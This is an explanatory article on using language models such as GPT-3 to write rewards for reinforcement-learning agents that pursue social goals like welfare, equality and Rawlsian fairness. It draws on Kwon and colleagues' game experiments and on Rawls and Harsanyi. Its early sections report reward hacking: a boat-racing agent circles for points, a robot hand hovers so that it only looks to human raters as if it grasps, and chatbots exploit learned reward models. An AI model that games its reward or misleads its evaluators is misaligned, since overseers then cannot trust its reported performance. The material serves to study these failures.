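# Using Language Models to Reward Reinforcement-Learning Agents for Meeting Social Objectives

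## Rewards, agents and language models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and over many attempts shifts towards actions that earn more reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the field's successes programs that beat champions at Go and poker and programs that control the plasma in fusion reactors. Every such program has a reward function, the rule that determines the reward. The rule for chess is short because it needs little more than +1 for a win, but a rule for a goal like "divide the money fairly" is harder to write.

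In the early 2020s, researchers began using large language models to supply the reward. These programs learn from vast amounts of text to continue or answer whatever text they receive. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a user's goal in words, asked it whether an agent's behaviour met the goal, and turned the answer into the reward. Some of the goals came from economics and political philosophy: total welfare, equality, Rawlsian fairness (do as well as possible by whoever gets least) and Pareto-optimality (nobody can gain without somebody losing). Their 2022 version of GPT-3 is long out of date, but the set-up is still a good place to start.

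### The reinforcement-learning loop

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a column of five cells as a small example. The agent occupies one cell and can move up or down. The run ends when the agent reaches either end cell. It earns a reward of 1 for entering the bottom cell and no reward otherwise.

The cell the agent occupies is the state, and the move up or down is the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always go down" is a policy, and here it's the best one. On each step the policy picks an action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the loop starts over until the run, or episode, ends. The aim is to find the policy π with the largest expected total reward from the starting state s₀:

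V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here R is the reward function, s and a are the state and action at each step, and E is the average over all random outcomes.

Designers usually add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Suppose the agent starts in the middle cell and γ is 0.9. Going straight down brings the reward on the second step, so it is worth 0.9. Going up first and then down brings it on the fourth step, so it is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. If γ is 1, both routes are worth 1 and the agent has no reason to prefer the shorter one. Only the reward on the next step counts when γ is 0, so neither direction is better from the middle cell.

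The agent has to learn these values. In one common method, Q-learning, it keeps an estimate for each pair of state and action. After every move, it shifts that estimate towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate for the new state. The cell beside the goal reaches the value 1 first, then the cell above it reaches 0.9 and the next 0.81, and these values lead the agent to the policy "go down". For their simpler games, Kwon and colleagues used DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network produces the estimates. Those games last a single step, so the agent takes one action and receives one reward, and there are no later rewards to discount.

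The learning rule uses only the numerical value of the reward. If somebody moved the reward of 1 to the top cell, the same algorithm would learn to go up. A person, a formula or a language model could supply the number without any change to the algorithm, so a language model is easy to plug in. Because the algorithm takes the number as given, any errors in it carry over into what the agent learns.

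### Why reward functions are hard to write

Some researchers hold that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. Murphy calls this the reward hypothesis and comments that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Even someone who accepts it for fairness still has to find the right signal, and people have chosen the wrong one for far simpler goals.

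A well-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Researchers trained an agent with the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there knocking them over, repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The learning algorithm worked correctly, but the reward function left out what its users cared about, and the agent exploited that omission, which is known as reward hacking.

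The true reward is the reward function that an experimenter writes down as the correct reading of the objective. A proxy reward stands in for it during training. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) defines hacking formally. Roughly, a proxy is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. In the paper's illustration, the true reward rises at first and then drops while the proxy keeps rising, so anyone who watched only the proxy would think that training was going well. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers wrote proxy rewards by hand for a range of environments and found hacking in 5 of 9 settings. A flawed proxy therefore doesn't always ruin the result, but the risk is high for anyone who can't check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats hacking as a daily practical issue and recommends logging the real measures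 of the task separately from the training reward.

Training on the true reward sometimes gives the agent nothing to learn from. In the dungeon game NetHack, winning is easy to detect but so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would almost never receive a reward. Designers therefore commonly use the game's score, which also rises when the agent kills monsters or collects gold. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

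Mathematics offers a partial remedy. Suppose a designer wants to add encouragement along the way, as when a football-playing agent gets a little extra for touching the ball. Murphy points out that such an agent may learn to touch the ball, back off and touch it again. If the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any fixed score for states, this can't pay. What the agent gains on entering a good state it gives back on leaving, and the totals match the original ones up to a constant. The best policy therefore stays the same. But the proof protects only the original reward function. If that function already misses the point, the added term keeps the mistake exactly as it was.

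Rewards for social goals have similar gaps. If an agent gets a reward of 1 whenever two players receive equal amounts, it can earn that reward by settling on the outcome in which both receive nothing.

The other traditional approach is to learn the reward from human judgments instead of writing a formula. People label examples of behaviour as good or bad, and a statistical model learns to predict the labels. This prevents the crudest errors but not reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects while people judged its success on a screen. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

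Learning a reward from labels also takes a lot of labelling. Kwon and colleagues tested this in a negotiation task where the aim was to reward a particular bargaining style. They gave GPT-3 and a conventional supervised model the same three labelled negotiations. The supervised model needed hundreds more to label new negotiations about as accurately as GPT-3. Each new user would need a new set of labels, because users want different things. In a salary negotiation, for example, a working mother who needs a livable wage may want a stubborn agent, while a new hire who hopes for good relations with the company may want a versatile one. There is no obvious formula for "versatile", and a few hundred labels is a lot to ask of each user.

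### Prompting a language model for the reward

A prompt is the text that a user gives to a language model. It can state a task that the model was never specifically trained for, without changing the model's weights. In zero-shot prompting, the user gives only the name or description of the objective, for example by listing the possible outcomes of a game and asking which give the greatest total welfare. In few-shot prompting, the user adds a few labelled examples, such as three negotiations, each with a yes or no and a short reason. Zero-shot prompting suits concepts that textbooks have defined many times, while few-shot prompting suits concepts that a user can recognise but struggles to define.

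A language model can turn such a prompt into a reward in two ways.

In labelling, the language model reads a description of what the agent did and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether it meets the objective. The agent's reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies this as an "implicit" reward model, which is apt because nobody sees the rule behind the answers.

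With reward code, the language model writes the reward function as a program. A person can read the program before training starts, and it runs without the model. Research on language models as reward designers is still active. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on reusing modules in reward design, cites work on Minecraft, robot manipulation and vehicle platoons.

Either way the result is a proxy reward, and everything in the last section about proxies applies to it. Prompting changes how much effort it takes to get one. It also adds a difficulty, because the answer may depend on how the user words the prompt. Kwon and colleagues say they did not know in advance how much work users would have to put into the wording.

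### The difference from feedback training of chatbots

Companies use similar methods to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a chatbot's answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well on the reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another language model makes some or all of the comparisons.

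The clearest difference is that chatbot training trains the language model itself, whereas Kwon and colleagues trained a small separate agent and used GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, only to answer questions. For the simplest games, the agent was a modest neural network that chose among four options and trained for 500 steps. Murphy covers the two approaches under separate headings, "RL for LLMs" and "LLMs for RL".

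The second difference is how the reward is produced. Kwon and colleagues describe feedback training as fine-tuning a language model, or adjusting its weights, on large amounts of user data. They instead prompted their model with a few examples or a phrase. This difference is less clear-cut than the first, because a prompted model can also supply the judgments in AI feedback.

The two practices share a weakness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes chatbots that exploit their learned reward functions by producing text that the reward model scores very highly and human raters score badly. An agent in a game with four outcomes has far fewer ways to do this. It can exploit the reward only if the language model has labelled one of the four outcomes wrongly, and anyone who knows the true reward can check all four in a minute. This is a good reason to begin with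 small games, and to be cautious about applying their results to large ones.

### Reading a payoff table

Such small games usually come as a payoff table. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

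Player 1 picks the row and Player 2 picks the column. The first number in the chosen cell is Player 1's payoff, and the second is Player 2's. For example, if Player 1 defects and Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 5 and Player 2 gets 0. Each of the four cells is a joint outcome, a combination of both players' actions and the payoff each receives.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint outcome in which neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own action. The only one here is mutual defection, where a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone rises from 3 to 5. Yet both players would be better off cooperating, with 3 each instead of 1.

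The payoff is what a player receives from the game, and the reward is what the agent receives in training. A designer can set them equal or make them different. Suppose first that they are equal and that the other player cooperates with probability β. Cooperating then earns 3β on average, and defecting earns 5β + (1 − β), or 1 + 4β. Defecting earns 1 + β more on average, whatever β is, so an agent that learns from its own payoff learns to defect. Two such agents end up with a payoff of 1 each. Murphy gives the general result for two-player, two-action games: if both players keep changing their policies in small steps to increase their own payoffs, they may never settle, but if they do, they settle at a Nash equilibrium.

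Suppose we keep the game the same but reward each agent with the sum of the two payoffs. The four cells are then worth 6, 5, 5 and 2. Cooperating earns 6β + 5(1 − β), or 5 + β, and defecting earns 5β + 2(1 − β), or 2 + 3β. Cooperating now earns 3 − 2β more than defecting, which is at least 1, so the same learning algorithm leads both agents to cooperate and receive the original payoffs of 3, 3. Kwon and colleagues use this game to explain why a user might prefer an outcome that is not an equilibrium. Here, changing the reward took only one addition because the objective, maximizing the sum of the payoffs, is already a formula.

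## Four social objectives, defined exactly

The last calculation used a graded reward, with values of 6, 5, 5 and 2 for the four joint outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kwon and colleagues used a coarser true reward, which is 1 if the outcome meets the objective and 0 if it doesn't. Each objective therefore has to be defined as a test that an outcome passes or fails.

In the table, o is the joint outcome under test, o′ is any joint outcome in the same game, and u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs of Player 1 and Player 2.

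| Objective | Outcome o earns a reward of 1 if |
|---|---|
| Total welfare | u₁(o) + u₂(o) ≥ u₁(o′) + u₂(o′) for every o′ |
| Equality | u₁(o) = u₂(o) |
| Rawlsian fairness | min(u₁(o), u₂(o)) ≥ min(u₁(o′), u₂(o′)) for every o′ |
| Pareto-optimality | no o′ has u₁(o′) ≥ u₁(o) and u₂(o′) ≥ u₂(o) with at least one of the two strictly greater |

With more than two players, the sum and the minimum are taken over all of them, and equality requires all the payoffs to match. Equality depends only on the outcome's own payoffs, but the other three tests compare the outcome with the game's other outcomes, so payoffs of 2, 2 may pass those tests in one game and fail them in another.

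### The four tests on Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and each decides whether to swerve. Kwon and colleagues left the name and the story out of their prompt and listed only the actions and payoffs. If the first action is swerving, their version looks like this:

| Joint outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Smallest payoff | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness | Pareto-optimality |
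|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both swerve | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: only Player 1 swerves | 1, 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: only Player 2 swerves | 3, 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D: neither swerves | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A, B and C all have a sum of 4, so A is no better than B or C on total welfare. Moving from B to A takes 1 from the richer player and gives it to the poorer one, and *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) describes the utilitarian ranking as "blind" to transfers of this kind. But if A gave each player only slightly more, say 2.1, B and C would no longer maximize total welfare.

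Equality accepts the crash, so an agent earns as much for D as for A. In other games the result is worse. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of the game Battle of the Sexes, in which one player prefers a film and the other a ballet. If they go together, the payoffs are 2, 1 or 1, 2, depending on where they go, and if they go separately both get 0. The only outcomes with equal payoffs are the two in which they go separately, and these are also the only two that fail the other three tests. (Over many evenings they could even things out by taking turns, but a single round leaves no room for that.)

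Pareto-optimality excludes the crash in Chicken, because every other outcome is better for both players, but it doesn't rank the other three. Similarly, when two people divide ten euros, every division that hands out the whole amount is Pareto-optimal, including the one that gives all ten to one person. Rewarding an agent for Pareto-optimal outcomes can keep it from wasting what someone could have had, but the agent may settle on any of those outcomes.

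Any outcome that maximizes total welfare is also Pareto-optimal, because if one player could gain without the other losing, the total could still rise. But some Pareto-optimal outcomes fall short of the maximum total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two outcomes with payoffs of 0 and 5 are Pareto-optimal, but each has a total of 5, while mutual cooperation has a total of 6.

An outcome can be fair in the Rawlsian sense without being Pareto-optimal. Suppose a two-player game offers payoffs of (2, 2) and (2, 5), and no outcome has a higher minimum. Both outcomes are fair in this sense, although (2, 5) is better for one player and no worse for the other. A common fix is to break ties by the next-smallest payoff. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes this tie-break in its egalitarian objective, but Kwon and colleagues' definition does not.

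### Rawlsian fairness and the security level

Game theory has another quantity with almost the same formula, called the security level or maxmin value. It is the largest payoff a player can guarantee itself, whatever the others do.

Rawlsian fairness: max over joint outcomes o of [ min over players i of uᵢ(o) ]

Security level of player i: max over i's own actions of [ min over the others' actions of uᵢ ]

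The first formula takes the minimum over people and is a standard for judging outcomes from the outside. The second takes the minimum over the opponents' possible moves, includes only player i's payoff, and serves as advice to one cautious player.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the smallest payoffs in the four cells are 3, 0, 0 and 1, so Rawlsian fairness selects mutual cooperation. A player who wants the highest guaranteed payoff for themselves defects instead, because cooperating could bring 0 while defecting brings at least 1, which is the player's security level. If both players defect, they get 1 each, in the only cell that isn't Pareto-optimal.

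In Chicken, cautious play and Rawlsian fairness lead to the same outcome. Swerving guarantees a payoff of 1 and driving on guarantees only 0, so two cautious players both swerve and arrive at A, which Rawlsian fairness also selects. Someone who confused the two ideas would give the right answer on Chicken but might give a wrong one on the Prisoner's Dilemma. This confusion is a real possibility, because GPT-3's definition of Rawlsian fairness in Kwon and colleagues' experiment mixed the two.

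### Rawls's own principle

The name refers to the American philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* appeared in 1971. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it or their talents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* sets out his answer. Everyone must first have equal basic liberties. Social and economic inequalities are then acceptable only if they both attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and work to the greatest advantage of the least advantaged. This last condition is the difference principle. "Maximise the minimum payoff" abbreviates it and leaves a good deal out.

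One difference is the principle's subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* notes that Rawls wrote about the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions, because people are born into a position they did not choose and it affects their prospects for life. A single round of Chicken involves no institutions and does not determine anyone's prospects for life.

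Rawls also compared people by their primary goods rather than their payoffs. These goods include rights, opportunities, income and wealth, and *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)* describes them as general means that all rational persons presumably want, whatever their ends. The difference principle covers income and wealth, while other principles cover other goods. The least advantaged are usually a group rather than a single person. For example, Shenoy and Martin formalise the principle for a society divided into economic classes.

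Liberties also take priority over opportunity, and opportunity takes priority over the difference principle. A society may not take the vote away from its poorest members, even if doing so would make them richer. But a payoff table has already reduced everything to one number, so the rule of maximising the minimum selects "richer without a vote" if its number is higher.

The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, attacked the principle with small examples. In one, a society of two people has a surplus that it can't divide. It can either teach higher mathematics to a person with an exceptional gift for it or give a severely disabled person training that would help only slightly. Suppose the gifted person and the disabled person get payoffs of 10 and 1 if the society teaches mathematics, and 5 and 1.1 if it provides the training. The training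 is the maximin choice because it raises the minimum from 1 to 1.1, and it would still be the choice if mathematics gave the gifted person a payoff of a thousand. Harsanyi thought this absolute priority for the worst-off was plainly unacceptable.

Rawls replied that the criterion was never meant for such cases. Harsanyi quotes his sentence "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle" and calls this defence inept. Harsanyi replaced the two people with several hundred thousand gifted students and several hundred thousand disabled ones, and asked at what number of people the principles of morality were supposed to change. This is a good answer if only size matters, but Rawls's restriction to basic institutions is partly about the kind of case, since people can't leave the institutions they grow up under as they can leave a game. Whoever is right about societies, a two-player game is a small-scale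 case of the sort Rawls excluded. A designer who uses a reward that maximises the smallest payoff therefore can't use Rawls's defence to answer the training example.

Harsanyi also objected to maximin as a rule for individual choice under uncertainty. Under that rule, a New Yorker with an excellent job offer in Chicago and a poor one at home would have to take the poor one, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that this rule and the criterion for distributing goods are "two very different things". He also thought the rule was reasonable only under special conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these as follows: the chooser can hardly estimate the probabilities, can live with the guaranteed minimum and cares little for more, and the alternatives could have intolerable results. A game for a few points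 doesn't meet these conditions. So the job example is an objection to playing for one's security level in everyday life, while the training example is an objection to using Rawlsian fairness as a reward.

Some philosophers have stated a version much closer to the formula. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* calls it the ex-post difference principle. The value of a final outcome is the minimum well-being of any person in it, and the value of an uncertain prospect is the average of that minimum. Suppose a coin toss decides between B and C in Chicken. Each player gets 2 on average, the same as in A, but one of them will end up with 1 either way. So the toss is worth 1, while A is worth 2. Kwon and colleagues test only single outcomes, so the question doesn't come up there.

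The bare formula, which takes the minimum, is still called "Rawlsian". *Optimal Voting* (2026), for instance, labels it "Egalitarian or Rawlsian". Total welfare keeps more of its original meaning than the minimum does when applied to a payoff table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* observes that a utilitarian applies the same principle to single actions and to constitutions, so it can legitimately be applied to a small game.

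### From the sum to the minimum

A social welfare function is a rule that turns several people's payoffs into one number, so that outcomes can be ranked. The sum and the minimum are both examples, and both belong to a single family, the generalised p-mean. For n people with positive payoffs it is

M_p = ( (u₁^p + u₂^p + … + uₙ^p) / n )^(1/p)

When p is 1, the power mean of the payoffs is their ordinary average, which ranks outcomes exactly as total welfare does. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of the n payoffs), also called Nash welfare. As p tends to minus infinity, it becomes the smallest payoff. The lower p is, the more weight goes to whoever has least. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) uses this family, for p up to 1, to choose among reward functions that a language model has written.

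Three joint outcomes show the effect:

| Payoffs | p = 1 (average) | p → 0 (Nash welfare) | p = −1 | p → −∞ (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: 1, 12 | 6.5 | 3.46 | 1.85 | 1 |
| Y: 3, 8 | 5.5 | 4.90 | 4.36 | 3 |
| Z: 4, 5 | 4.5 | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4 |

The figure for Z at p = −1 is 1 divided by the average of 1/4 and 1/5, which is 1/0.225, or about 4.44. X ranks first by the average, Y by Nash welfare, and Z by the minimum. Z also ranks first at p = −1, so a fairly moderate concern for the worse-off player can lead to the same choice as the minimum, which is the extreme case.

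The family excludes equality and Pareto-optimality. None of these three outcomes satisfies equality and all three are Pareto-optimal, so a yes/no reward for either objective would be the same for all three, and the agent would learn nothing from it.

*Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) lists conditions that help identify the family. Two of them are that a gain for one person with no loss to the others should count as an improvement, and that, other things being equal, a more even distribution should rank higher. Equality as a yes/no test violates the first condition, because 0, 0 passes but 0, 1 fails. The minimum doesn't strictly satisfy it either, since 2, 5 scores no better than 2, 2, so the minimum appears only as a limit of the family. The sum satisfies the second condition only in the weak sense that evening out a fixed total never lowers its rank. This alone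 causes the three-way tie in Chicken. With any p below 1, A alone ranks first.

Somebody still has to choose p, and leaving the choice to a language model looks risky. In *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) estimated which p best described the choices of GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and two versions of Llama, none of them a current model. They gave each model a series of choices between two distributions of losses. (With losses, p starts at 1 and a higher p means more concern for the worst-off.) Each answer narrowed the range of possible values, and ten questions were usually enough. But in a disaster-relief scenario, the result depended on where the search began. All four models came out as roughly utilitarian when it began at 1, but tended to come out as more egalitarian when it began at infinity. The researchers suspect that the models were going along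 with whatever the first questions seemed to suggest. A user who asks only for a "fair" outcome may well get a value of p that comes from the wording.

### Comparing one person's payoff with another's

The sums and minima so far assume that a payoff of 2 means the same for both players, which need not be true in decision theory. A person's utilities are numbers that represent their preferences, including preferences between gambles. Multiplying all of these numbers by 10, or adding 10 to each, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes whether and how different people's utilities can be aggregated as a long-standing question in economics.

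In the game of Chicken, the outcomes that meet a social objective depend heavily on the payoffs. The table lists the outcomes that score highest on each objective, or satisfy its condition, after the payoffs change.

| Change | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness | Nash welfare | Pareto-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | A, D | A | A | A, B, C |
| Player 2's payoffs × 10 | B | D | C | A | A, B, C |
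| Player 2's payoffs + 10 | A, B, C | none | C | C | A, B, C |
| Both players' payoffs squared | B, C | A, D | A | A | A, B, C |

The first two changes do not alter either player's preferences, but they move the Rawlsian answer from A to C. Multiplying by 10 makes Player 1 the worse-off player in every outcome except D, so the highest minimum is now in the outcome where Player 1 does best. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* treats this systematically. The utilitarian ranking stays the same if one person's zero point shifts, but it can change if their unit does. The reverse is true for Nash welfare. Either change can alter the egalitarian ranking, but applying the same increasing transformation to everyone's utilities, such as the squaring in the last row, does not.

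The objectives therefore differ in the comparisons between people that they require. Adding payoffs requires knowing that a gain of 1 is equally large for both people. Using the minimum requires knowing only who is worse off and which outcome is best for the worst-off person. Harsanyi rejected maximin as a moral principle, but he saw a practical advantage for work on taxation in that it depends relatively little on detailed comparisons between people. He admitted that his own counterexamples assume such comparisons are possible, at least roughly. Pareto-optimality requires no comparisons between people, which is why its column never changes and why it can't choose among A, B and C.

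Rawls's primary goods are one way to avoid the problem, because an observer can count income without measuring anyone's satisfaction. An experimenter can also stipulate a common scale, as Kwon and colleagues in effect did by giving both players' payoffs as plain numbers. A designer with real users has to defend the choice of scale. If the payoffs are in euros, for example, total welfare means total money, and ten euros count the same for a rich player as for one who can't pay the rent.

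### What a yes/no reward loses

A yes/no reward and a graded reward based on the same formula have the same best outcomes. In Kwon and colleagues' matrix games, the agent directly selects one of the four joint outcomes, so it can reach the best one without a reward that measures how bad the others are.

The loss appears when the agent controls only part of the result. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other player always defects, the graded total-welfare reward is 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. The yes/no reward is 1 only for mutual cooperation, which is now impossible. Both actions therefore earn 0, and the agent has no reason to choose the better one.

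The problem is worse when outcomes depend on chance, because an agent with a yes/no reward maximises the probability of a perfect result, which may be quite different from doing well on average. For example, if the best possible sum is 6, one action might bring a sum of 5 every time, while another brings 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The yes/no reward is always 0 for the first action and averages 0.1 for the second, so the agent learns to choose the second. The graded reward averages 5 for the first action and 0.6 for the second.

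Grading doesn't help with every objective. One could grade equality by the gap between the payoffs, but the crash in Chicken would still get the top mark because its gap is zero. Pareto-optimality ranks one outcome above another only when it is better for everyone concerned, so any score that ranked A against B would need another standard, such as the sum of the payoffs.

Kwon and colleagues list the yes/no format as a limitation and suggest using the probability that the language model assigns to each word as a finer reward. This reward would be a number between 0 and 1 that measures the model's confidence in "yes", so an outcome that narrowly fails could still score near 0 if the model is nearly certain that it fails. For total welfare, the sum itself is a more natural finer reward.

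Another advantage of a graded sum or minimum is that it can be computed from a single outcome. The yes/no versions of total welfare, Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality require the whole list of alternatives. A prompt can easily list four outcomes, but a negotiation over several objects can end in many more ways, and a record of one negotiation doesn't show whether a better deal was available.

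## How a language model labels behaviour

A record of one negotiation shows how the agent bargained, though it may not show whether a better deal was available. Some objectives concern only how the agent bargains. For example, a user may want an agent that turns down insulting offers or sticks to its demands. Kwon and colleagues tested their labelling procedure on such objectives in two games.

### From an episode to a reward

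Before training starts, the user states the objective once, through a few labelled examples or a description. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The agent plays an episode.
2. A parser, f, turns the episode into text.
3. The training program joins four pieces of text into a prompt: a description of the task (ρ₁), the user's objective (ρ₂), the text of the episode (ρ₃) and a question about whether the episode meets the objective (ρ₄).
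4. The language model answers.
5. A second parser, g, turns the answer into a number, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".
6. The learning algorithm takes that number as the reward and updates the agent's policy.

In one line, with the pieces of text placed end to end:

reward = g( LLM( ρ₁ ρ₂ f(episode) ρ₄ ) )

The parsers are short programs that Kwon and colleagues wrote by hand for each game. The parser g searches the answer for "Yes" or "No". In the rare cases where it found neither, the researchers skipped the episode and left it out of their accuracy figures. The parser f affects the result more, because its output is the language model's only information about the episode. In the negotiation game, for example, f prints both players' final scores, so the model does not have to calculate them from the objects and their values to determine who did better.

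Only the first and last steps involve the reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the method works with any such algorithm. The researchers used DQN for one game and REINFORCE for the other. REINFORCE raises the probability of the moves in an episode in proportion to the reward that followed. The researchers set GPT-3's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 0 so that the same episode would get the same reward each time.

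For the first game, GPT-3 labelled 50 situations before training because the number of queries was limited. The saved labels then served as rewards during training. This works when a game has few situations or when a small sample of them is enough.

### Rejecting unfair offers

In the Ultimatum Game, one player (the Proposer) receives a sum of money and proposes how to split it with the other (the Responder). If the Responder accepts, both get their shares. If the Responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. An agent that plays the Responder and learns from its own payoff will accept any offer, because even a cent is better than nothing. People often do reject offers they find unfair, and Kwon and colleagues wrote five true rewards based on this behaviour:

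| Objective | The Responder should reject |
|---|---|
| Low percentage | any share below 30 percent |
| High percentage | any share below 60 percent |
| Low payoff | an unfair offer that brings less than $10 |
| High payoff | an unfair offer that brings less than $100 |
| Inequity aversion | anything except an exactly even split |

One version of the prompt contained ten examples, each with a proposed split, the Responder's reaction and a yes or no for whether the outcome was desirable. For instance, rejecting 22 cents out of $10 was desirable, while rejecting $5.79 was undesirable. Another version contained a single example followed by a short explanation. The researchers compared GPT-3 with a small supervised model trained on the same examples.

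With ten examples and no explanations, GPT-3 and the supervised model labelled new offers about equally well. With a single explained example, GPT-3 remained accurate while the supervised model got much worse. Averaged over the objectives, labelling accuracy was 0.91 and agent accuracy 0.90 with GPT-3, while both were 0.67 with the supervised model. When the researchers removed the explanation from the single example, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by 31.67 points on average and agent accuracy by 28.8.

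The wording of the explanation makes the size of this drop less surprising. According to the 30 percent version, the Responder should reject the offer because $0.22 is less than $3, which is 30 percent of the $10 total. Kwon and colleagues stress that the prompt does not explicitly mention the true objective, but this comes very close to stating it. Without the explanation, the example shows only that a share of 2.2 percent is too low, which fits a threshold of 5, 30 or 60 percent equally well. A labeller that assumes 30 percent when the user means 60 will be wrong about every offer in between, however capable it is.

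The explanation also makes the comparison uneven with the supervised model, which took only numbers as input and never received it. The experiment supports the claim that a language model can use a sentence of explanation that a conventional classifier can't, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 learns more than the supervised model from the same example without an explanation.

Both methods labelled inequity aversion perfectly, so this objective did not show which was better. It was probably too easy because the researchers generated the offers at random, in amounts such as $9.21 and $0.79. Hardly any such offer is an exactly even split, so a labeller that always favours rejection will almost never be wrong.

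### Four ways to negotiate

The second game, DealOrNoDeal, lasts longer. Alice, the agent in training, and Bob, a fixed partner, divide a set of books, hats and balls. Each has private point values for the objects, and both get 0 points if they fail to agree. In one example from the prompt, Alice values a book at 1 point, a hat at 4 and a ball at 1. She gets one book, one hat and four balls, for a total of 9 points. Bob gets the other book, which is worth nothing to him.

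The players don't write free text. They choose among five kinds of move (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end), and a negotiation can last up to 100 steps. Alice first learned to imitate human negotiators from recorded negotiations. Kwon and colleagues then trained her further on 250 combinations of objects and values, with GPT-3's labels as the reward. For each of four styles, the prompt contained three example negotiations, each with a yes or no and a short explanation. The last three columns describe how the trained agents negotiated:

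| Style | True reward is 1 if Alice | Alice's points minus Bob's | Share of Alice's moves that were unique | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | never makes the same proposal twice | 0.17 | 0.99 | 98% |
| Push-over | gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 0.82 | 100% |
| Competitive | gets more points than Bob | 2.92 | 0.74 | 88% |
| Stubborn | repeats the same proposal | 1.36 | 0.52 | 82% |

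The styles are clearly different. The stubborn agent also failed to reach a deal in almost a fifth of its negotiations, which left both sides with nothing. Its reward did not discourage this, because an agent can repeat a proposal until the negotiation breaks down and still count as stubborn.

GPT-3's average labelling accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for a supervised model trained on the same three examples. Agents trained with GPT-3's labels reached 0.80 accuracy, and those trained with the supervised model's labels reached 0.33. Agents trained on the true reward reached only 0.84, so most of the shortfall from a perfect score with GPT-3's labels came from the difficulty of learning the game rather than from wrong labels. The supervised model labelled the versatile style as accurately as GPT-3 did, but mostly by answering "no", which taught the agent little.

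These figures all depend on a true reward that the researchers wrote. To test whether the method works without one, they ran a pilot study with ten people. Each participant chose a style, either one of the four or one of their own, without seeing how the researchers had defined it. The participant then looked at ten negotiations, picked three, and marked each with a yes or no and a short reason. The researchers trained one agent on these examples and another on the same examples with the answers reversed. Participants watched both agents in ten new negotiations and rated from 1 to 5 how well each fitted the chosen style. The agent trained on the correct labels averaged 3.72 and the reversed one 1.56, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

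The chosen styles included "polite", "considerate" and "ambitious", so the method isn't limited to styles with a clear definition. But the study compared the agent with one trained to do the opposite of what the user wanted, which is easier to outperform than an ordinary agent with no particular style. Because the study did not include an ordinary agent, the result shows that the labels pushed the agent in the right direction, but not how much closer they brought it to the user's wishes.

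### Explanations and wording

A user who writes a prompt has to choose a name for the style, some examples and the reasons that go with them. Kwon and colleagues varied these one at a time for the stubborn style:

| Prompt | Labelling accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 |
| "Headstrong", "obstinate" or "froward" in place of "stubborn" | 0.91 |
| Other example negotiations | 0.93 |
| Other explanations, or none | 0.79 |
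| Supervised model, for comparison | 0.58 |

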